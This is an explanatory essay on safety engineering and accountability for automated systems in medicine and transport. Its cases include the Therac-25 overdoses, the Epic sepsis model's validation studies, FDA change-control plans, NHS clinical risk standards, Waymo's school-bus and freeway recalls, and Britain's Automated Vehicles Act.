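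The measurement would be valuable even if it changed nobody's behaviour. The earlier estimate for the blood thinner program, that a dangerous recommendation reaches a patient about every 500 days, was based on the assumption that nurses catch nine in ten. If they catch only 45 of 60 planted errors, and do equally well with real ones, a dangerous recommendation will reach a patient about every 200 days. The managers who set staffing levels would then know that the check is weaker than stated in the safety case, and they would have to answer for leaving it that way.

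## What has safety engineering changed in medicine?

A human check offers little protection if the machine gives its operator false information. Hospitals learned this from the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine whose display could indicate that no dose had been delivered after a massive overdose. The machine injured six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, some fatally.

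### The Therac-25

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as strong, because a filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the filter and other equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive many times the intended dose.

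An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) found that the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), replaced many of these with software checks in the Therac-25. One programmer had written the software over several years, reusing parts of an older machine's program. AECL drew up a fault tree in 1983 but left out programming errors. It estimated a one in 100 billion chance that the computer would select the wrong energy, and gave no justification for the figure.

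The first known victim, a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt a burning heat during treatment and told the technician that the machine had burned her. The technician said this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. He asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out, and its engineers said it could not. The machine's printout feature was off that day, so the hospital had no paper record of the treatment.

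Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did after its frequent malfunctions, and repeated this until the machine locked. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault, but the company blamed a faulty switch and claimed that its repair had made the system at least 100,000 times safer. The Canadian radiation regulator and a consultant hired by the clinic's owner both called for an independent device to check the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one at the time.

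In February 1986 AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could not have overdosed a patient and that there had been no other incidents, although a patient from Marietta, Georgia, had sued the company over an overdose three months earlier. Investigators found a software fault only after two more overdoses in Tyler, Texas, that March and April. If an operator corrected a prescription quickly enough, treatment could start with the wrong settings. A different software fault caused another overdose at Yakima the following January. The Therac-20 had the same fault that caused the Tyler overdoses, but its hardware interlocks had prevented injuries.

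AECL had repeated warnings and enough control over the design to act on them, so these accidents don't fit Matthias's description of harms that nobody could foresee. But nobody outside the company could put the evidence together. US law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries, and the hospitals with injured patients didn't know about one another. Government auditors found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures involving devices in hospitals.

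In February 1987 the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective and concluded that software alone could not guarantee its safety. AECL eventually added a circuit that cuts off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, and a separate sensor for the turntable. Users also asked for a printed audit trail and access to the source code. Leveson and Turner report that AECL's representative told them the computer had too little memory for an audit trail and refused to give them access to the code.

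From 1990 US law required hospitals to report device injuries as well, and the FDA extended its procedures to cover software. The engineering lesson has been followed less consistently. In *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observes that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls those backups.

### Dividing the work between maker and hospital

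Makers of medical devices now manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard whose steps follow much the same order as in other safety engineering. They must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the benefits, collect information after release, and reopen the analysis if an assumption proves wrong. Under this standard, AECL would have had to revise its fault tree after the first patient was burned.

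England gives the makers of health software and the hospitals that use it separate duties, because a maker can't control how a particular hospital uses its product. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes two standards from 2009. DCB0129 requires makers to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 requires organisations that use the software to assess the risks of using it in their own setting. For the triage tool described earlier, the maker's safety case would cover how many urgent patients the tool misses, and the hospital's would cover whether nurses have time to check it.

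The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* says that the hospital must also confirm that the maker has met DCB0129, the standard for makers, and should not adopt the product otherwise. A maker that has already followed ISO 14971 must still follow DCB0129 because, according to the service, the international standard does not fully cover the NHS's requirements.

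These duties have less legal force than their wording suggests. NHS bodies must "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which NHS England published in 2018. Parliament has since replaced that phrase with a duty to comply and, from February 2026, allowed standards to bind IT suppliers too. But NHS England expects to use these powers for future revisions, so the old duty still applies to the current versions. In 11 focus groups in 2025, makers and care providers called for clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the standards. NHS England acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address the new risks of AI.

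A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. The day before, the UK's device regulator, the MHRA, published an expert commission's recommendations in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), with one chapter on regulation throughout a product's life and another on responsibility across the health system. National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* reports that the government has accepted all 44 recommendations and plans to monitor AI devices throughout their use. This commits the government to act but does not yet change what hospitals must do. Critics writing in *BMJ Innovations* say the NHS's digital plans lack the necessary safety arrangements and risk "propagating patient harm at an unprecedented scale", according to Healthcare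 in Europe's *From bricks to clicks* (2026).

The United States relies more on review before sale. Most devices go through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. No national rule requires an American hospital to write its own safety case for the software it buys.

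### How a maker can update a device within agreed limits

Regulators used to assume that a device would stay much the same, and its maker had to apply again before making any significant change. This discouraged companies from retraining a learned component, even when retraining would make it safer. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get certain changes approved in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the method, and FDA issued the current edition in August 2025.

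Suppose the maker of the brain scan program described earlier wants to improve it on scans from older machines. The process would run like this:

1. The maker describes the change. It will retrain the program on more scans from older machines without altering its purpose. FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the maker can test.
2. The maker writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, and sets the pass marks. The new version might have to find at least 95% of bleeds on older machines and no fewer than before on newer ones. The test scans must be independent of the training scans and should generally come from other hospitals.
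3. The maker assesses the benefits and risks of the change, such as extra false alarms, and explains how the protocol will control them.
4. FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorises both. Its letter identifies the plan by title and version number.
5. The maker retrains the program and runs the tests. If the update matches the plan and passes, the maker can release it without applying again. It must document the decision, and the label should explain the change to users.
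6. If the update fails or falls outside the plan, the maker will probably need a new authorisation before releasing it.

Suppose the retrained program finds 97% of bleeds on older machines, up from 90%, but only 96% on newer machines, down from 98%. It may well be better overall, but it fails the second pass mark. The maker can't lower that mark on its own after seeing the result, because FDA expects to review almost any change to the plan. Silicon Valley Bank faced no such review when it changed the assumptions in its interest-rate model after a bad test.

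FDA's guidance is not binding, but a device that departs from its authorised plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can go to court to have it seized. The law also requires a competitor that seeks clearance by comparing its product with an updated device to use the version FDA originally reviewed. Otherwise, a series of small changes could become the standard for the whole market without a fresh review.

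The FDA has authorised plans through all three of its review routes, according to Healthcare Dive. The plans make it much easier to tell whether a maker did what it promised, but they depend on the maker to run its own tests honestly, since the FDA doesn't see the results before each release. A hospital that tested the earlier version on its own patients also has to notice the update and decide whether to test again.

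### The Epic sepsis model

Many hospitals can adopt a machine-learning system before anyone independent has checked it. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it, though the FDA had not reviewed it. The model only warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, whereas the AI Clinician advises on treatment.

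Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their hospital's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

At the alert level studied, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. Roughly one in eight of those (843) involved sepsis. The model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of all sepsis cases. Many of the 843 patients it caught were already receiving antibiotics on time. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not treated them promptly, so staff would have had to respond to 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alert might have helped.

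The study also reported the area under the curve, a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. The model's result was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations, with the lowest value worse than guessing.

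One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals wanted to know which patients were becoming septic, but Epic had measured how well its model predicted which patients would later be billed for sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by detecting cases that doctors had already recognized.

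In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in live use on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The second version did better than the first at every site.

| Health system | Area under the curve | Score at which it caught 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
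|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The score needed to catch 60% of cases differed so much between hospitals that one could not safely copy another's setting. If Michigan had used Emory's score of 37, it would have caught far fewer cases. The last column shows patients who became septic in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's early scores for such patients, so the researchers excluded them. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching only about 42% of all cases, although many of the excluded patients may have been visibly ill on arrival.

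Most alerts are still false, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours. The study wasn't designed to test whether the model saves lives. It does report that hospitals are slow to replace a model that has done poorly in independent tests. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

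Responsibility for a patient whose sepsis the first version missed is hard to assign. Epic could say that its figures were accurate by its own definition, and the hospital could say that it had relied on a major supplier. The doctor was supposed to notice sepsis with or without an alert. Before 2021 a hospital could perhaps plead ignorance, though it had the records to run the same test that Michigan did. After the Michigan study, a hospital that kept using the first version without checking it locally was much harder to excuse.

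### A maker that accepts liability

Digital Diagnostics, an Iowa company, developed a system first called IDx-DR and now LumineticsCore. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to blood vessels that can cause blindness, and gives its result without a doctor interpreting the images. In 2018 the FDA authorised it for adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of the disease. It reports only whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist.

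Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues had tested it in 2017 on 900 people at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after brief training, and specialists at an independent reading centre judged who had the disease. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the system identified 173 of them (87%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). Both figures exceeded the targets set before the trial, 85% and 82.5%. But with only 198 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be a few points below the 85% target.

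The trial tested the product in the setting where clinics would use it, which is one reason it is better evidence than Epic's original figures. The product's narrow purpose also makes failure easier to identify, because it only has to detect whether the patient had more than mild retinopathy when the clinic took the photographs.

Abràmoff argues that the maker of an autonomous diagnostic system should be liable for harm caused by its result, and his company carries malpractice insurance for this. The American Medical Association has also called for developers of autonomous systems to bear liability. The company accepts liability for a wrong result only when a clinic uses the product properly and for its authorised purpose. A clinic that tests a patient outside the authorised group, or fails to arrange a specialist appointment after a positive result, would itself be responsible for that error.

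This narrows the liability gap for the roughly 13% of cases that the system misses, since a patient can claim against an insured company. The company has accepted the cost of a residual risk that it measured and published, which doesn't make it blameworthy for each missed case. Few makers of advisory software have offered similar terms. They have less reason to while a doctor remains responsible for the final decision and can become what Lawton and colleagues call a liability sink.

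### What recalls and injury reports reveal

The reporting duties that followed the Therac-25 accidents produce records that researchers can search. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices, or about one in 16. The most common problem was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that early use exposes faults that review before sale misses.

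Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports of injuries and malfunctions to 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023. They found that a few products accounted for most of the reports.

Neither count measures how often AI harms patients. A recall may concern a device's battery or cable rather than its AI, and a conscientious company may recall more often than a careless one. Nobody knows how many times doctors used each device, so the reports cannot give a rate. The reports are also least likely to capture the errors typical of a learned component. Staff notice when a machine breaks, but if an eye test wrongly clears a patient whose sight fails two years later, the clinic may never connect the two. Most devices with no reports could therefore be very safe, or they could make errors that nobody has detected.

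### Language models in the clinic

Doctors now use language models to write notes, search medical literature and suggest diagnoses. The rules for these products depend on what the maker says they are for. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside medical device law, even if a doctor asks it about a patient, because its maker doesn't market it for diagnosis.

In 2016 the US Congress also excluded some clinical decision software from medical device rules. To qualify, software must advise health professionals and not patients, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professionals review the basis for its recommendations so that they need not rely mainly on it. A tool that answers a doctor's questions with references may qualify, but one that reads X-rays does not. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach further by saying it would not enforce device rules against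 some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation.

The condition about independent review is based on the assumption that a professional who sees the reasons can judge them. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because physicians who believed that a source supported the tool's wrong answer usually abandoned their own correct one. A product can therefore avoid regulatory review because doctors can check it, even if they often check it badly.

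Ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, are harder to classify. US makers generally treat them as administrative software. In England, NHS guidance from 2025 says that a product using generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device, while one that only transcribes speech may not be. The two clinical safety standards also apply, although NHS England lists ambient voice technology among the technologies they do not adequately cover.

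Suppose a patient says that penicillin once made her throat swell, and an AI scribe leaves this out of the summary. The doctor, with 12 more patients to see, signs the note. A month later a colleague reads it and prescribes penicillin. The doctor who signed is the easiest person to blame, and should have caught the omission. But the scribe's maker knew that summaries sometimes drop important facts, and the hospital decided how much time doctors would have to read them. If the hospital deletes the recording once a doctor signs, nobody can establish whether the patient mentioned the allergy. The Therac-25's users wanted an audit trail for the same reason, and a lack of computer memory no longer prevents keeping one.

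Language models can also reduce errors. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, a model checked clinicians' records during visits and flagged possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The two groups' patients did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. Clinicians still made the final decisions, so they remained accountable for them.

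Utah began testing a different arrangement in January 2026, allowing a company called Doctronic to use AI to renew certain repeat prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the company took out malpractice insurance to cover the system. As with the eye test, the task is narrow and an insured company takes responsibility for the result. But 250 renewals without a serious error would show only that the rate of serious errors was probably below 1.2%. If thousands of people take a medicine, a rate just under that could still mean dozens of serious errors, so the state would need to keep checking after doctors stop reviewing every renewal.

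## What has safety engineering changed in transport?

Driverless taxis already operate without anyone approving each turn, whereas doctors planned to review each of Utah's first automated prescriptions. Safety therefore depends on the engineering done beforehand and on how quickly the company notices and corrects its mistakes. Waymo, the leading operator in the United States, has left a detailed public record of both. Between December 2025 and November 2026 it filed at least five recalls with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, after its cars passed stopped school buses, entered deep water and drove into closed freeway lanes. Over the same period it reported far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have.

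### Which standard covers which failure

Carmakers divide their safety work among several international standards. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, for example when a chip fails or a software bug releases the brakes. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for someone to avoid that harm (1 to 3). As a shortcut, they can add the scores to find which of the standard's four levels of rigour applies, from A for a total of 7 to D for 10. Level D sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

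The third rating assumes that someone can take control. A fault that a driver could easily correct might score 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which is level B. In a driverless car nobody can correct it, so the same fault scores 10 and needs level D.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as built, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on setting safety requirements for learned components, choosing and checking their data, arguing that they are safe enough and monitoring them after release. It is a provisional specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard. US federal law doesn't require companies to follow any of these documents.

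Suppose a car drives past a stopped school bus. If a camera cable failed, ISO 26262 covers the problem. If the camera worked but the sun hid the bus's lights, ISO 21448 covers it. If the training data contained too few buses with flashing lights, engineers would also use ISO/PAS 8800. Waymo attributed its school bus violations to a conflict between two things the car was designed to do, which falls mainly under ISO 21448.

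### The school bus violations

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and down its other side. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

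Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded many more violations. On 20 November the school district, Austin ISD, told Waymo that it had counted 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place.

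Waymo explained why it recalled 3,067 vehicles in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car out of the way.

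The first event that Waymo later traced to this defect happened on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and on 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to issue an urgent fix. Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November, so it gave the district its assurance on the day the work began. Some of the five later violations may have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

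The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during morning and afternoon school bus hours, School Transportation News reported. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service because it believed the fix was good enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

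On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The NTSB, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, who advises driverless cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied. Nobody was hurt.

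On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update.

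The fix may have worked even though most of the incidents came after it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the ten school weeks before the fix and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it. Most would have come after the fix, although the weekly rate had halved. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because the totals are confidential in NHTSA's filing, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo says that its cars have had no citations since March.

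The fix may also have corrected the defect it targeted but left other causes of cars passing school buses. On 12 January, for example, the car apparently moved off because of the assistant's answer, not because its software classified it as blocking the bus. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), and the August release can't have caused any that happened before it. A company can verify that it has removed one cause of a hazard without validating that its cars now remain stopped for school buses.

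### Who failed at which step?

The public documents allow a partial answer.

| Duty | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Find the hazard | Waymo designed its cars both to stop for school buses and to avoid blocking them | Whether anyone analysed how these aims could conflict |
| Set the requirement | The fix gave staying still priority over getting out of the way | Whether an earlier requirement already did so |
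| Test the August release | Cars began to pass buses within days of its wide release | Which school bus tests Waymo ran, and who approved the release |
| Check the fix | Waymo reported successful validation, but incidents continued | Whether they had the same cause |
| Provide a sound human fallback | A remote assistant gave a wrong answer | What the assistant could see, and how much time and training they had |

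The evidence is strongest for the August release, in which a change to one component altered how an older feature behaved. Regression testing should catch this kind of fault. Hazard analysis could also have helped. An analyst using STPA would list "moves off while the stop arm is out" as an unsafe control action and then ask why a car might do it. One plausible reason is that the software classifies the car as being in the bus's way, since Waymo had built a feature to make cars move in that situation.

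The remote assistant is the easiest person to blame for the January incident and could become a moral crumple zone. The assistant may have had a poor view, or other cars driving past may have made the bus look inactive. The design also let one mistaken answer release a car that had correctly stopped. Waymo could instead require the car to stay still until its own sensors detect that the stop arm has folded away, or until a second assistant agrees. Either rule would sometimes cause delays, and remote staff might struggle to provide a second opinion when they are under as much pressure as Waymo's were during the San Francisco blackout.

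The companies publish little about their remote staff. Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other developers how often these staff step in, and all seven refused to say, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Markey also found that only Waymo used staff overseas, and that many of its assistants had no US driving licence. Someone who has never driven in America may not know its school bus laws, though a licence wouldn't guarantee a right answer. California's 2026 rules include new standards for remote staff, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

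NHTSA has asked Waymo for most of the missing information. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, the agency demanded Waymo's criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped bus, video of any remote assistance, the cause of each incident, every relevant design change and the process for grounding the fleet. Full answers would let the agency trace a violation back to a decision, but the public can trace it only to Waymo and two of its committees. Waymo told NHTSA that its Field Safety Committee ordered the fix and its Safety Board ordered the recall, but the recall report does not name any member of either body or anyone who approved the August software.

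The penalties also differ greatly in size. Austin's tickets cost $300 each, so fines for all 19 violations would have come to $5,700. Failing to answer NHTSA's letter could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day.

### Floods, construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo's other recalls in 2026 involved cars that mishandled floods and freeway construction. In those cases, the company instead restricted where its cars could go while its engineers looked for a repair.

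| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | First response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (25E084) | 3,067 | Moved off while the bus was still signalling | Software update, with service continuing | NHTSA is investigating the update |
| Flooded roads (26E026) | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water but did not stop | Limits by place and weather | Final repair still in development at filing |
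| Construction zones (26E035) | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones at speed | Limits on freeway driving | Software update, then more incidents |
| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept going | No freeway driving | Final repair in development |

The flood recall began with one incident on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit, and drove in at reduced speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. This let Waymo narrow the operational design domain without first retraining or rewriting the software. But how well the restriction works depends on the company's information about rain and drainage. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo announced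 another suspension over flooded areas about two weeks after the recall.

A ban on freeway driving is easier to enforce because a car that stays off freeways can't enter a freeway construction zone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, in which Waymo cars drove past signs that closed a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction because they gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

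*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and filed a new recall. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

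The restrictions were effective each time, but Waymo lifted them too early. After the April incidents it worked on planned closures, but in May its cars entered construction lanes in a different way. By November Waymo had good reason to doubt that fixing the latest cause would be enough.

The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how much evidence Waymo would need before returning to freeways. If the fleet passes 1,000 closed lanes a week, eleven incidents in just under six weeks is roughly one per 500 closures. To show that new software had reduced the rate below one in 1,000, Waymo would have to pass about 3,000 closures without an incident. With a safety driver in each car, it could collect that evidence without relying on the software it was testing. A rate of one in 1,000 would still mean about one incident a week, so Waymo would probably want a stricter target.

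Waymo could have applied the same approach to school buses. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the company had options short of a full suspension, such as putting safety drivers in its cars at school times or using bus tracking software to avoid the buses. He also wants people outside the company to have a say in when to suspend a fleet. In November 2026, California's regulator, not Waymo, first took the cars off the state's freeways.

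### How Waymo's crash record compares with human drivers

Waymo has a serious argument for keeping its cars running. It said in September 2026 that they are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, every suspension puts some passengers in more dangerous cars.

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, compared the company's driverless cars with human-driven vehicles in a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They counted Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They used police and mileage data to estimate how often human-driven vehicles crash in the same areas, adjusting for where in each city Waymo drives most. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. They had so few serious-injury crashes that the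 true reduction in those crashes could plausibly have been as low as 40%, which would still be a large benefit.

In a 2024 study, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars using liability claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars would have. Insurers lose money if they underestimate claims, so Swiss Re had a financial reason to get the comparison right.

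Waymo employees helped write both studies. Critics also object that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic brakes, so it is a lower standard than a sober driver in a new car. They add that many minor crashes go unreported, so researchers have to estimate part of the human rate, and that the 56.7 million miles exclude freeways, so they provide no evidence about freeway driving. These points could change the size of the benefit, but they are unlikely to account for a difference as large as 85% or 92%.

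Deaths are harder to assess. NHTSA put the fleet's total at over 100 million miles in July 2025. At two million miles a week, the total would have passed 220 million by September 2026, even without the fleet growing. That is still short of the 275 million miles without a death in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

Koopman objects that if passing school buses was a new problem in autumn 2025, the earlier safe miles came from different software and didn't predict how the new version would behave. The recall report supports him on this, since Waymo traced the defect to one release.

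Crash rates also miss violations that hurt nobody, such as failing to stop for a school bus. It is unclear whether Waymo is worse than people at this, though Koopman roughly estimates that it may be ten times worse. School Bus Fleet notes that human drivers committed most of the thousands of violations Austin recorded in the 2025–26 school year, but there are also far more human drivers. A fair comparison needs the number of times each group encountered a stopped bus. NHTSA has asked Waymo for its number, and the question can't be settled without it.

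Comparing an automated car with a human driver can be just as difficult in a single crash. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But NHTSA noted that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared. Waymo's comparison measures how well the car reacted, but investigators also have to ask whether it should have been travelling at 17 mph.

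### Britain decides in advance who answers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for a self-driving car before the car may drive itself. The government may authorise a vehicle only if the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The Act's safety principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. The responsible company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is usually the vehicle's maker or software developer. It must make sure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally for as long as it is in use. This duty covers software updates, so a British company could not treat a release like Waymo's in August 2025 as separate from the authorisation.

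If nobody in the car could take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. If an incident like the one on 12 January happened in Britain, the regulator could examine the design that let the car rely on one answer and, separately, the operator's arrangements for its remote staff. The same company could hold both roles, but it would have to answer for each. If someone in the car is ready to take over, that person generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. This makes it harder for a company to shift its blame onto the person in the driver's seat, as may have happened after the Uber crash in Tempe.

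The Act also makes it an offence for the company to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if this leads to a death or serious injury. The company must nominate someone to be responsible for the information it supplies, and that person can also be prosecuted. Someone who left the dragging out of a report, as Cruise did, could face criminal charges under such a rule. Separate inspectors investigate incidents to prevent further ones rather than to assign blame, which should make staff more willing to talk.

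An earlier law, from 2018, requires the insurer to pay the victim when an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. This closes most of the liability gap, because the victim doesn't have to prove a defect in a neural network.

These arrangements are largely untested. In 2025 the government said it planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. The Act also leaves the responsibility gap open when a car meets a situation that no reasonable analysis would have found, although the authorised entity must still correct the problem and may face sanctions.

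### A safety case that can stay in a drawer

American law has no single equivalent rule. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) reports that police in California can now cite the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. At the federal level, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly when it finds a defect.

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require a safety case for every version of an automated driving system. The maker would have to argue, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The maker would also have to describe the operational design domain, the hazard analyses and the criteria for judging performance, and explain how the car meets a list of competencies, including responding to school buses and obeying traffic law.

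In return, states could not ban the sale or introduction of a system that had such a case. They would keep control of traffic law and insurance, and victims could still sue under common law. The bill has not become law. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that a House panel approved it by 12 to 11 in February 2026, after Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had helped write it, withdrew her support.

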